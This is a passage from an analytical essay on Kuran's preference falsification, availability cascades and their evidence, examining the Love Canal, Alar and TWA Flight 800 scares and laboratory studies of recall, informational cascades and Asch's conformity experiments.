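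Kuran admired the French historian Alexis de Tocqueville for guarding against this by relying almost entirely on documents written before 1789. The same precaution would help in studying a scare about a chemical, because minutes and letters from the time are better evidence of who doubted the danger than interviews ten years later.

### How hidden doubts die out

Kuran's point that hidden opinions eventually become unthought applies to more than doubts about risk. Living Economics, a website that summarises his 1995 book, gives the example of equal education for women.

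An opinion can fade as one generation replaces another, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 60 in every 100 people privately doubt an official claim, and 10 of them say so. Every ten years, 20 of the 100 die, in the same proportions as the rest, and 20 young people replace them. The young take their opinions from what they hear in public, so one in ten of them doubts the claim and says so. The number who doubt it falls to 50 after ten years, 42 after twenty and 26 after fifty, while the number who say so stays at 10.

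The gap between private and public opinion has shrunk from 50 points to 16, although the penalties for speaking out are as severe as ever. A researcher who measured only the gap might conclude that people had become freer to speak. A sudden reversal has also become less likely, because fewer people are hiding dissent that they would voice if others did.

Personal experience slows this process down. If Kuran is right about Eastern Europe, many people were privately hostile to communism even after four decades of official praise for it, perhaps because they could see the shortages for themselves. People can't see or taste trace chemicals in drinking water, so doubts about a small risk depend much more on somebody voicing them.

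### Scares and silences

During a scare, a private sceptic's threshold is the share of neighbours who must openly doubt the danger before the sceptic will. Suppose the ten people in the example live near a waste dump, and only one of them calls it harmless. The second resident is a doctor who has kept quiet to avoid upsetting her patients. When a patient asks her directly, she admits that she drinks the water. In the first society in the table, her admission could end the scare in a week, with no new evidence about the dump. Nine residents would then call the dump harmless, but some of them would still be afraid of it and might later say that they never believed the story.

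Hidden worry works in the same way. In a town that depends on one factory, workers may hide their fear of the fumes because they expect their neighbours to accuse them of threatening everyone's jobs. If one of them falls ill and complains, dozens of others may complain too. Outsiders would probably conclude that the illness had caused the fear, even though much of the town had been afraid for years.

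Accidents complicate the comparison with revolutions. A worker's illness makes it easier to complain, but it is also evidence that the fumes are dangerous, so it can both lead people to voice fears they had hidden and create new ones. In Kuran's 1989 model, private opinions stay fixed as more people join in, and only what people say changes. In a town deciding whether fumes are harmful, each new complaint could also persuade someone who had been calm. Anonymous surveys taken before and after the illness would help distinguish these explanations for a surge in complaints. Private worry should already have been high if people had been hiding it, and should have risen afterwards if they were reacting to the illness or to each other.

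### When expressed opinions change private ones

Duffy and Lafky (2021) describe a bar where everyone might secretly prefer a piña colada but keeps ordering the socially acceptable beer. Kuran's 1989 model takes private preferences like these as given. Newer models of opinion in networks give each person a private opinion and an expressed one, and let each affect the other.

Suppose residents near a dump would rate their worry at 30 out of 100 based on their own evidence alone. A fifth of the town are campaigners who always say 80. Each of the other residents forms a private opinion halfway between their own rating and the average opinion they hear. They then state an opinion halfway between their private one and that average. Once opinions stop changing, the average stated opinion is 55. The ordinary residents privately rate their worry at about 43 but say about 49.

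The gap between what people think and what they say can be small even when social influence is large. An anonymous survey of these residents would find a gap of only about 6 points. But their stated worry would have been 30 without the campaigners, so other people have raised it by about 19 points, and roughly two-thirds of that increase is now sincere.

If the residents give no weight to their own evidence, everyone ends up at 80 and the gap disappears. This is Kuran's change from the unthinkable to the unthought, but within one generation. The result depends on how much weight people give their own evidence, which is hard to measure, and the halves in this example are only convenient numbers.

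Other models let people dissent by degrees instead of requiring them to be wholly for or wholly against. Such models can distinguish Iran, where Khomeini's followers were fierce from the start and moderates joined later, from the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, which began moderately and grew fiercer. Modellers have also let people sound each other out in private, so that they become more confident that others will join after meeting a fellow dissenter and less confident after meeting a loyalist.

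How much of society each person can see also matters. In the first society in the table, the second person will speak out once she sees 20 percent of people dissenting. If she knows only five people and the lone dissenter is one of them, she already sees 20 percent and will speak out. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) uses computer simulations to test whether Kuran's theory can explain why such political cascades are possible but rare. The simulations required a more precise version of the theory than Kuran had given.

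### Eastern Europe in 1989

The theory's most prominent test came a few months after Kuran published the 1989 article, when communist governments collapsed across Eastern Europe. He had described how a government that seems unshakeable can lose its support in weeks, but he had not predicted that this would happen in Eastern Europe.

In the 1991 article, as Shelli Gimelstein (2013) summarises it, Kuran gives three reasons why most people had put up with these governments: officials punished opponents, citizens had to display support, and few people knew how many others shared their dislike. Under the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, people began to criticise the system more openly, which lowered thresholds. Successful protests in one country encouraged people in the next, and each revolution took less time than the one before. Small concessions, as in Czechoslovakia, led protesters to demand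 more.

The Czech playwright Václav Havel told the US Congress in February 1990 that the police had last arrested him on 27 October 1989. Two months later, on 29 December, a parliament left over from the communist period unanimously elected him president. Some of the members who voted for him had presumably supported the government that arrested him, so their votes are at least as good an example of preference falsification as the silence that came before.

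Other scholars stress the weakness of the governments. Chirot's *What Happened in Eastern Europe in 1989?* treats economic failure as the most visible cause. The historian Stephen Kotkin argues that the communist establishment brought itself down, and that the opposition's importance outside Poland is largely a fiction. He describes East Germany as a Ponzi scheme that fell in a bank run. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books found this account stridently revisionist.

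Economic failure helps explain why people were unhappy, but it had lasted for years, so it does little to explain why the governments fell within a few months of each other. Kotkin's comparison to a bank run is closer to Kuran's theory than it looks. In a bank run, people withdraw their money because others are doing so, and each person has a threshold, the number of withdrawals by others that will make him withdraw too. If Kotkin is right, the important thresholds belonged to officials rather than demonstrators. Kuran allows for this, since his model gives influential people more weight and he counted the officials' acquiescence among the causes.

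The more serious difficulty is that people might have been reacting separately to the same news. Soviet troops had helped crush earlier uprisings in East Berlin, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. By the autumn of 1989 it was fairly clear that Gorbachev would not send them again, which made protest safer for everyone at once. In Leipzig, East Germany, about 70,000 people marched on 9 October and more than 100,000 a week later. The second crowd may have been larger because the first was so large, or because the police had not fired on it. The shortening intervals between revolutions can be explained in the same two ways, because each success encouraged people in the next country and showed them what Moscow would tolerate.

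Organisation also matters. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) traces talk of "Twitter revolutions" during the Arab Spring of 2011 back to Granovetter and Kuran, and objects that this talk left out important things. A list of thresholds, for instance, does not show who booked the hall or printed the leaflets. Kuran did give organisation a role, writing that a slightly larger or better organised pressure group might succeed where a small one had failed.

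### What could refute the theory

Any outcome fits some set of thresholds. If a protest grows, the thresholds must have been close together, and if it stalls, there must have been a gap between them. Since nobody measured the thresholds beforehand, neither result counts against the theory.

Much of the evidence for hidden dissent also dates from after the event. Kuran's evidence that many Iranians resented having to join the Shah's political party comes from accounts written after the revolution, which his own theory gives us reason to distrust. He acknowledges in a note that people who served a fallen government have a strong incentive to say they did so only out of fear.

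Kuran's choice of cases is another weakness. He deliberately studied only revolutions that nobody expected, and compared this to medical research on why apparently healthy people die of heart attacks. This is a reasonable way to look for a mechanism, but it leaves out countries where just as many people hid their discontent and no revolution followed. It therefore cannot show how often hidden dissent leads to a revolution.

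The clearest evidence against his theory would be secret records or anonymous surveys from before an upheaval showing that most people sincerely supported the old order. That would suggest they changed their minds only when the crowds appeared. The order in which people joined is another check, because among people who faced similar risks, those with the strongest private objections should usually come out before those with mild ones. Comparing similar towns can help here, as it does with scares. If one town happened to have a larger first demonstration, perhaps because of the weather, its second should be larger too.

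Kuran's claim about memory is easier to check, because researchers can compare what people say they used to think with what they said at the time. He cites studies showing that after an election more people claim to have voted for the winner than did. This fits his account of late joiners, although some of these voters may simply misremember.

The theory also implies that surprises should be less common where people can vote in secret and talk to pollsters without fear, since private opinion is easier to see there. If sudden reversals were just as frequent and unexpected in such places, that would be evidence against the theory, unless people there were also hiding their views from pollsters.

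In *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, Kuran (1995) argued that some revolutions will always be unexpected. The article appeared in a journal symposium on prediction, alongside one by the sociologist Randall Collins on the Soviet collapse. Collins had forecast the decline of Soviet power years earlier, based on the strain of holding together a large empire. Both could be right, since one can forecast decline over several decades without knowing the month in which crowds will appear.

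Kuran was more hopeful about measurement. In 1989 he thought that work at the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, might soon make it possible to track a society's revolutionary potential. He also saw that announcing a high potential might start a revolution, because people would learn how many others agreed with them, or might prompt the government to prevent one.

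## Case histories: Love Canal, Alar and TWA Flight 800

Kuran and Sunstein's 1999 article uses three American scares as its main examples. They drew on press reports, a campaigner's memoirs and other scholars' accounts, and had no surveys of people's hidden opinions. For two of the scares they relied heavily on *But Is It True?*, a sceptical book about environmental alarms by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky.

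Kuran and Sunstein claim that in each scare the public greatly overestimated the danger, and that it did so because people were reacting to one another. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, people in a town can drive one another to panic over something that really is harmful.

### Love Canal

Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in Love Canal, an abandoned waterway. It then covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for one dollar. A school and a playground were built on the site, and the surrounding neighbourhood grew to more than 200 houses.

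In 1976, after several unusually wet years, the canal overflowed. The local press began to report burnt children, nauseating smells and black sludge. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that they were not threatening and that the water was safe to drink. In June 1978 Lois Gibbs, a local housewife, read the newspaper stories and started going door to door with a petition. She became president of the homeowners' association and the best-known campaigner. The local health department tried to calm people with figures from blood studies but did not explain what the numbers meant, and one mother of three sick children began to cry when she looked at them.

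In early August the state health commissioner, Robert Whalen, declared an emergency. He told people to stay out of their basements and avoid food from their gardens, and he asked that pregnant women and children under two move out temporarily. Gibbs demanded to know what the dump would do to everyone else if it could hurt those women and children. Within days President Carter declared a federal emergency. Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families at the state's expense.

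Scientists soon began saying that people were exaggerating the danger, and Carey toned down his statements. But early in 1979 Congress heard about studies reporting very high rates of miscarriage, nervous breakdown and urinary disease. Other scientists discredited the studies two years later. In 1980 a study for the Justice Department found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Somebody leaked it before the EPA's reviewers had checked it, and the New York Times put it on the front page in May. That month some residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. A panel of experts appointed by Carey endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but its conclusions had no noticeable effect.

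Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste sites. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion. The EPA had been drafting such a law before the scare, but Kuran and Sunstein think the publicity was crucial to its passage. In polls at the time, 80 percent of Americans wanted prompt federal action on dangerous dumps.

### Was Love Canal dangerous?

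Kuran and Sunstein wrote in 1999 that the state's follow-up studies had found no abnormal health trends among Love Canal residents, citing a review of "unfounded health scares" by the American Council on Science and Health. According to the journalist Elliott Negin, in *The Alar "Scare" Was for Real* (1996), that group's funders included Dow Chemical, Monsanto and Union Carbide. That funding makes the review a weak basis for the claim, though it doesn't make the claim false. The state published its full cancer results only ten years after their paper.

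For *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (2009), Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues followed 5,052 people whom New York State had interviewed between 1978 and 1982. They matched the names against the state's cancer registry and found 304 cancers diagnosed between 1979 and 1996. At the rates for people of the same age and sex elsewhere in the state, excluding New York City, there would have been about 320. People who had lived closest to the canal did not have clearly more cancer overall than those who had lived farther away.

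The results for bladder and kidney cancer were less reassuring, with rates 44 and 48 percent higher than expected. Judging from the margins of error, there were roughly 23 bladder cancers where 16 were expected, and 12 kidney cancers where 8 were expected. Chance could easily produce differences this large, but other researchers have linked both cancers to chemicals like those in the canal, so these are the cancers where one would look for an effect. Gensburg and colleagues also found a much higher rate of bladder cancer among people exposed as children, but this rested on two cases.

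The study could have missed a real danger. Half of its participants were 30 or younger when follow-up began, so most had not reached the ages at which cancer is common by the time it ended. It also left out anyone diagnosed before 1979, and the researchers could only estimate exposure from where and when people had lived.

Birth defects were a worry as well as cancer. The state's preliminary findings included a higher rate of them among former residents, according to Scott (2008), in *Former Residents Gather for 30th Anniversary of Love Canal Emergency Declaration*. Gibbs nevertheless dismissed the state's work as a "final whitewash".

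Currie, Greenstone and Moretti (2011) studied waste sites more generally, using births between 1989 and 2003 in five large states to mothers who lived within five kilometres of a Superfund site. They compared mothers within two kilometres of a site with those slightly farther away, before and after the clean-up. This helps to separate the site's effect from other differences between the groups, such as income, as long as those differences did not change at the same time. Living close to a site before its clean-up was associated with a 20 to 25 percent higher risk of congenital anomalies. If 30 in every 1,000 babies would otherwise have had one, that is six to eight more per 1,000.

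This is hard to reconcile with the view, which Kuran and Sunstein quoted with approval, that the risk from waste sites is almost negligible. But it does not show that Superfund was a good use of $13.6 billion. Kuran and Sunstein pointed out that tobacco was killing about 400,000 Americans a year, and the same money might have saved more lives if spent on reducing smoking.

Criticism of the Love Canal chromosome study was justified. According to Gensburg and colleagues, it had no comparison group, it relied on volunteers, and the laboratory staff knew whose samples they were examining. A better-designed study later compared residents' chromosomes with those of people in another Niagara County neighbourhood, away from any waste site, and found no difference.

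The label "mistaken scare" fits the second relocation much better than the first. In the second, Carter moved the 700 families amid publicity about a study that did not hold up. The 239 families in the first lived closest to the dump, and tests had found numerous chemicals in the air of basements beside it. Kuran and Sunstein go too far when they write of the contamination "assuming it occurred". They cite a 1982 EPA study that found no evidence of contamination in 6,000 samples of soil, air and groundwater, but the state had moved the nearest families out four years earlier. The reassurance about drinking water was also irrelevant, because the neighbourhood was on the public supply and the main concern was indoor air.

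### Did fear spread from neighbour to neighbour?

Of the three cases, Love Canal provides the best evidence that people were reacting to one another. In the memoir that Kuran and Sunstein quote, Gibbs describes anxious groups talking all over the neighbourhood and residents who missed a meeting hearing about it from others. She also says that families who used to quarrel now had their air readings to talk about. Unlike people in the model of informational cascades, these residents could see some of each other's evidence, though they had little idea how to interpret it.

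Whalen's emergency declaration could have been part of a cascade. Kuran and Sunstein say he was responding to the outcry. If so, the residents' fear produced an official warning that frightened them further, as the theory describes. But his department had been testing air and soil since March and had surveyed the 239 families nearest the canal. According to *Love Canal*, published by Gibbs's own organisation, the Center for Health, Environment & Justice, the department found more reproductive problems among the women and high levels of chemicals in the soil and air. If Whalen acted because of these results, the residents were responding to new information about the dump.

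He may well have had both reasons, and minutes of his department's meetings that summer would help to settle how much each one mattered.

The national reaction is harder to classify. Most Americans who wanted the government to act on waste sites had never met anyone from Love Canal. They had seen television programmes and magazine covers about it, and each could have become alarmed independently of the others. If there was a cascade, it ran through editors and politicians who kept returning to the subject because the public was worried. We cannot tell from the poll figure whether that happened.

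### Alar

Alar was the trade name of daminozide, a chemical that apple growers used to keep fruit on the tree longer and make it redder and firmer. It breaks down into UDMH, especially when apples are heated to make sauce or juice. In January 1989 the manufacturer, Uniroyal, was halfway through a two-year study of the health effects. Rats and mice given moderate amounts of Alar did not develop more tumours than usual, but those given high doses of UDMH did.

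The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental campaign group, estimated from the early results that Alar would give cancer to about one in 4,200 preschool children exposed to it, or between 4,700 and 6,200 children in all. In February the CBS programme *60 Minutes* presented the claim to some 40 million people in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. The actress Meryl Streep founded a group to campaign against pesticides. The NRDC said it wanted the message repeated so often, and in so many places, that ordinary consumers could not avoid it, which makes it a clear example of an availability entrepreneur.

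Schools removed apples from their lunchrooms, and shops took them off the shelves. One person asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months, and the Department of Agriculture set aside $15 million to buy surplus apples. In June, Uniroyal stopped selling Alar for use on food.

Kuran and Sunstein contrast the campaigners' figure with the EPA's estimates of 1 in 111,000 and, later, 1 in 250,000. They leave out an estimate the EPA had published before the broadcast.

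| Estimate | Risk | Cases per million people exposed |
|---|---|---|
| NRDC, early 1989 (preschool children) | 1 in 4,200 | 238 |
| EPA, 1 February 1989 (deaths, lifetime exposure) | 1 in 20,000 | 50 |
| EPA, in response to the NRDC | 1 in 111,000 | 9 |
| EPA, later analysis | 1 in 250,000 | 4 |

The first two rows measure slightly different things, so the ratio between them is only a rough guide. Still, the campaigners' figure was about 60 times the EPA's last one, and nobody at the EPA seems to have defended it.

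The second row comes from the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency has proposed* (1989). On 1 February the EPA announced that it wanted to ban Alar and urged Uniroyal to withdraw it in the meantime. *U.S. Seeks Ban on Pesticide for Peanuts, Apples* (1989), in the same newspaper, reported that the agency's acting head, John Moore, said the evidence was not conclusive enough to suspend Alar's use at once. The EPA had therefore decided to seek a ban before *60 Minutes* alarmed the public, so the scare does not explain that decision. It probably explains why Uniroyal gave up so quickly, and it certainly explains why people stopped buying apples.

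### The argument over the science

The EPA continued to consider Alar a cancer risk after the panic died down. In May 1989 it proposed ending all use on food because UDMH caused tumours in laboratory animals, and in November it accepted Uniroyal's request to cancel those uses, according to its *Daminozide (Alar) Pesticide Canceled for Food Uses* (1989). Its *R.E.D. Facts Daminozide* (1993) classed both Alar and UDMH as probable human carcinogens. The agency still allowed Alar on greenhouse flowers, where it estimated the cancer risk to workers at no more than 1.4 in a million and called that risk reasonable. Its last estimate for apples was about three times as high and applied to children, who had not chosen to take the risk.

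Kuran and Sunstein cite a United Nations panel that found Alar did not cause cancer in mice and was not dangerous to people. Negin replies that two expert bodies of the World Health Organization concluded that UDMH, the chemical Alar turns into, was a carcinogen. Both statements can be true because they are about different chemicals, but people who ate apple sauce consumed both chemicals.

Two prominent doctors defended the science behind the campaign. David Rall, a former director of the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, told Negin that it was "preposterous" to say there was no evidence of a substantial risk. Philip Landrigan chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee on children and pesticides. According to *Alar and apples*, a page on the campaigning website SourceWatch, the committee's 1993 report found that the official limits ignored how much more fruit children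 eat, how little they weigh and how sensitive they are to toxic substances. Landrigan said that this put the NRDC on the right track. The committee's finding supports the group's particular concern about children, but not the figure of 1 in 4,200.

Even people who defend the campaign accept that the public overreacted. Negin says that viewers mistook a danger that builds up over many years for an immediate one. University of Washington Magazine's *Risky business* (1993) quotes experts who said that a glass of juice made from treated apples was less dangerous than peanut butter or bacon. Even a risk that small may not be worth taking for a chemical that only improves how fruit looks and keeps. Kuran and Sunstein discuss Alar as if it killed pests, which makes its benefits sound greater than they were.

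Neither side's other evidence settles much. The growers sued CBS and lost, which Negin treats as a vindication of the programme. But the courts held only that the growers could not prove the programme's claims false, and did not find that the claims were true. Negin also reports that the industry had largely recovered by late 1990, so the scare cost less than the first six months suggested, though the recovery came too late for any growers who went bankrupt in 1989.

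"Mistaken scare" is a fair description of parents' fear of giving their children apples in the spring of 1989, but a poor one of the ban on Alar.

### Was the apple panic a cascade?

Forty million people heard the same claim on the same evening, so much of the panic may have consisted of parents deciding separately to stop buying apples. According to NRDC's *All About Alar*, sales stayed low for most of 1989 even for varieties that growers did not usually treat. This shows that people avoided apples indiscriminately, but they could have made that mistake independently.

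The schools' decisions to stop serving apples are better evidence of a cascade. A parent who had missed the programme but heard that the local school had stopped serving apples had a new reason to worry, based on other people's reactions. If these decisions mattered, apple sales should have fallen further in towns where schools acted early than in similar towns where they did not. Sales records might have allowed this comparison, but Kuran and Sunstein make no such comparison.

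They also argue that doubters softened what they said or kept quiet because no official wanted to seem careless about children's health. This is plausible, but their example points the other way. EPA officials, the sceptics whose opinion counted most, said publicly in the middle of the panic that the campaigners had vastly exaggerated the risk.

### TWA Flight 800

TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Rumours of terrorism spread, airports across the country tightened security, and the White House set up a commission on aviation safety and security. Forty-five days later the commission proposed extensive new safeguards against terrorism, and within another month President Clinton had signed most of them into law. Kuran and Sunstein cite estimates that put the direct cost to taxpayers at $400 million a year and the total, including costs to consumers and producers,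 at more than $6 billion.

They think the measures may even have caused deaths, because some people drive when flying is slower and more expensive, and driving is much more dangerous. Between 1960 and 1995, the fatal accident rate in commercial aviation fell from 0.011 to 0.0005 per million miles flown. If the measures had prevented one crash as deadly as Flight 800 every ten years, their direct costs alone would have been about $17 million for each life saved.

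When Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein wrote about TWA Flight 800, investigators had recovered about 95 percent of the wreckage but had not established the cause of the crash. In August 2000 the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates air accidents, concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in the aircraft's centre tank. It was not certain what had ignited the vapour but thought the most likely source was a short circuit, which airport security could not have prevented.

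The public was wrong about the crash, and on this point the label fits better than in the other two cases. That does not show that the security measures were a mistake. The risk of terrorism in 1996 did not depend on what had destroyed one aircraft, and in September 2001 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people, though the measures did not stop them either. Judging the measures requires an estimate of how many attacks they were likely to prevent, and knowing the cause of this crash barely helps with that.

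Flight 800 is the weakest of the three examples of a cascade. Kuran and Sunstein describe it as a striking case of a quick cascade, but people reacting separately to the news would also have produced a sudden demand for action. Kuran and Sunstein mention rumours, which do pass from person to person, but they don't trace how the rumours spread or show that people who had heard them wanted tighter security more than people who had only seen the news.

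Kuran and Sunstein make their most interesting claim about preference falsification in the TWA Flight 800 case. They say there are indications, which they don't specify, that officials did not believe terrorists had caused the crash and only pretended to take the idea seriously because denying it would have seemed callous. But nobody knew the cause at the time, so an official who talked about terrorism in public might have thought it possible.

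### The quiet years before the alarm

Kuran and Sunstein give smoking, poor diet and lack of exercise as examples of the opposite error, too little concern about a serious danger. But Americans had heard many warnings about smoking, so their calm looks more like people's tolerance of familiar, voluntary risks than a fear of speaking up.

Love Canal and Alar each had an earlier period that fits the idea of delayed alarm better. People reported chemical smells, fires and small explosions at the canal before 1976. The research firm Calspan later found drums at or just under the surface and recommended covering the canal with clay and installing drains. According to the Center for Health, Environment & Justice, the city did little except put window fans in a few of the worst-affected homes. Complaints about this were reasonable without any exaggeration.

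The delay is easier to date with Alar. After researchers had found tumours in mice and hamsters fed UDMH, the EPA said in 1980 that it would carry out a special review, but the review did not begin until 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *It's About Apples, and Growers' Attempt to Make Them Redder*. The official in charge said the agency did not know how much UDMH people were consuming, and Uniroyal's toxicology manager said it had taken a couple of years to develop a way to detect it in food. The law also required the EPA to show that the risks outweighed the benefits. Growers kept using Alar on apples until 1989, 21 years after the government first allowed it.

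Neither delay is evidence of preference falsification. The EPA had announced its concern about Alar, so nobody was hiding it. Parents were calm because hardly anyone had told them about it. The city of Niagara Falls may have ignored the advice about the canal because its officials thought the drums were harmless or the work too expensive. Showing that social pressure kept worried people quiet would require letters or internal records in which they expressed fears they denied in public.

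Gibbs and the NRDC spread some claims that were badly wrong, but their campaigns look better given that officials had been slow to act on problems they already knew about. For Love Canal and Alar, Kuran and Sunstein counted the harm caused by the alarm but left out the harm from the years of inaction before it.

### How much the three cases can support

Kuran and Sunstein say they chose these cases because they "nicely illustrate" regulation that followed cascades rather than sound evidence. They add that their general argument does not depend on the examples, so a reader who disagrees about one case is disagreeing only with their reading of that case.

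Cascades could happen elsewhere even if none happened at Love Canal, so doubts about that case do not refute the mechanism. But Kuran and Sunstein also argue that harmful cascades are frequent and expensive enough for Congress, the courts and the executive to need new safeguards against them. A few cases chosen because they fit cannot establish how often cascades happen or what they cost. Kuran and Sunstein say that many other examples would have served, and mention Agent Orange, asbestos in schools and car airbags, but each of these would need the same checking. Two of the three cases they thought clearest look less clear once later or omitted evidence is included, so it would be surprising if all of the others held up.

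Kuran and Sunstein did not look at campaigns that failed. Presumably other worried neighbourhoods in the 1970s had a leaking dump, a determined organiser and a local newspaper, and most Americans never heard of them. If many had everything that Love Canal had and no scare followed, the theory is incomplete. If nearly all were less contaminated, the contamination itself may explain more than the theory allows.

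Kuran and Sunstein joke in a footnote about another problem with the method. They admit that they are exploiting the availability heuristic by telling vivid stories to persuade people that it matters. Someone who has just read about the woman who cried over a page of numbers will find it easy to believe that such scares happen all the time.

Kuran and Sunstein's weakest claim concerns falsification. They distinguish knowledge falsification from preference falsification, then write of Love Canal, "Plainly, all such forms of falsification were present." But they cite no official who said one thing in private and another in public, and offer only motives for doing so. Carey was running for re-election, residents were calling him a murderer, and critics of the alarming studies risked fierce attacks. These are good reasons to suspect that some people hid their doubts. But Carey moderated his statements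 before the election was over, when scientists told him that the danger was exaggerated, and the experts he appointed publicly contradicted the alarming reports.

They also claim that the extra support for relocation would have disappeared in a secret ballot of officials. Nobody held one, so this is untested.

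## Laboratory experiments on recall, shared fear and conformity

The case histories do not show whether people frightened one another or became frightened separately. Laboratory experimenters control what each person sees and hears, which makes these two possibilities much easier to tell apart. But most experiments test only one part of the theory, usually on students and with little at stake.

### Recall and judged danger

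Tversky and Kahneman's best-known result, on whether K is more common as the first or third letter of a word, is weaker evidence than it seems. All five consonants they tested appear more often as the third letter than as the first, but most consonants do the opposite. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased Due to Availability?*, tested a wider range of letters and found that people did not generally judge them to be more common as the first letter.

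Another study in the 1973 paper more closely resembles the effect of publicity. Tversky and Kahneman played people a list of 39 names, made up of either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men or 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people who judged whether the list contained more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

People who judge from memory how common something is may be relying on how easily examples come to mind or on how many they recall. Schwarz and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, separated the two by asking people to recall six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively. Those asked for twelve rated themselves as less assertive than those asked for six, presumably because the last few examples were hard to find. One vivid case might therefore do more to make a danger seem common than a long list of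 cases that takes effort to remember.

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues told one group of Americans that about 50,000 people a year died in motor accidents and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. This pattern alone is weak evidence of availability, since uncertain guesses tend to drift towards the middle. But people also overestimated dramatic causes compared with quiet ones. They thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, though disease killed about 15 times as many, and that homicide killed more people than diabetes.

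Combs and Slovic (1979), in *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death*, counted the stories about deaths in two local newspapers, one in Oregon and one in Massachusetts. Disease killed almost a hundred times as many people as homicide, but the papers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on disease. The public's errors in judging how often each cause kills broadly matched the coverage. Combs and Slovic warned that this correlation does not show that the coverage caused the errors, because editors may print more about the deaths that readers already find alarming.

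Later tests compared availability with other explanations. In *How Do People Judge Risks*, Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012) asked students about many causes of death and checked which rule best predicted their answers. The best predictor overall was the number of cases each student could recall among family, friends and acquaintances. Feelings of dread mattered relatively more when students rated how risky a cause was than when they estimated how many people it killed.

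This fits poorly with the idea that publicity drives people's errors. People's acquaintances mostly die of common causes, so counting those deaths gives a fairly accurate picture. But hardly anyone knows a victim of a waste dump or a plane crash, so people may have little except the news to judge those dangers by.

News can also raise alarm without any cascade. In *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation*, an experiment on health advice from generative AI, people rated the risks higher after seeing messages that stressed the risks than after seeing messages that stressed the benefits. Which message people saw accounted for about a fifth of the variation in ratings that the experiment's other factors left unexplained.

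### Copying other people's guesses

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) used coloured balls to test the reasoning behind informational cascades. One urn held two light balls and one dark, and the other held one light and two dark. The experimenters picked an urn at random and let each student privately see one ball from it. The students then guessed the urn one after another, each hearing the earlier guesses but not seeing the earlier balls. They earned money for a correct answer. Each ball had a two-in-three chance of indicating the correct urn, the same as the clues in the waste dump example.

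Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses outweighed the ball a later student had drawn, and some settled on the wrong urn. The students had no reputation at stake in their guesses, so this is good evidence that people can copy one another into a mistake without social pressure.

However, people copy less readily than the theory assumes. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments of this kind. A perfectly rational player would abandon her own clue as soon as it was more likely wrong than right, but the average player did so only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded about 2 to 1. *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, 2007) tested much longer lines of players and found that cascades kept breaking and re-forming, more often on the correct side. A thousand residents are therefore unlikely to go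 on calling a dump dangerous because of two clues, unless something other than copying keeps the doubters quiet.

These experiments do not show whether the theory is right that cascades can make outcomes arbitrary. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) came closer to showing this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They let more than 14,000 visitors to a website listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some visitors chose alone, while the rest joined one of eight separate copies of the site, where they could see how often earlier visitors to that copy had downloaded each song.

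Different songs became hits in different copies, although every copy had started with the same songs and no downloads. The songs that people liked best when choosing alone rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but the results for the other songs varied widely. Comparing similar towns would help to identify a cascade in the same way, and here the comparison did identify one. However, the experiment involved musical taste and not fear.

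### Agreeing with a wrong majority

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, tested whether people would say something they could see was false. He put a male student in a room with six to eight others, all secretly Asch's accomplices, and asked each person in turn which of three lines matched a fourth. People working alone got it wrong less than 1 percent of the time. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the accomplices all gave the same wrong answer.

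The 123 students gave the majority's answer in 36.8 percent of these rounds, an average of between four and five times out of twelve. About a quarter never gave it, and a few gave it nearly every time.

The number of opponents mattered only up to a point.

| Opponents | Wrong answers (percent) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 13.6 |
| 3 | 31.8 |
| 4 | 35.1 |
| 7 | 37.1 |
| 15 | 31.2 |

Kuran's 1989 model assumes that the rewards of belonging to a side grow with its size. In Asch's conformity experiments, the pressure on a subject stopped growing once about three or four people opposed him. But Asch's accomplices were strangers who could not reward the subject, and a town of five thousand can punish a dissenter more than a town of fifty can.

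The majority's unanimity affected the students more than its size did. When one other person gave the correct answers, the students made a quarter as many errors. A dissenter who was wrong also reduced errors. When the majority chose a moderately wrong line and the lone dissenter chose a worse one, the students' errors fell to 9 percent. When the dissenter's answer lay between the truth and the majority's, the majority's influence fell by only about a third, and most students who erred gave the moderate wrong answer.

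Many people who privately disagree with a majority thus seem to need only one other open dissenter before they speak up. In the threshold model, their thresholds are low but not zero, so one early dissenter could lead several others to speak. Asch's students felt warmly towards the ally but denied that his example had led them to answer independently.

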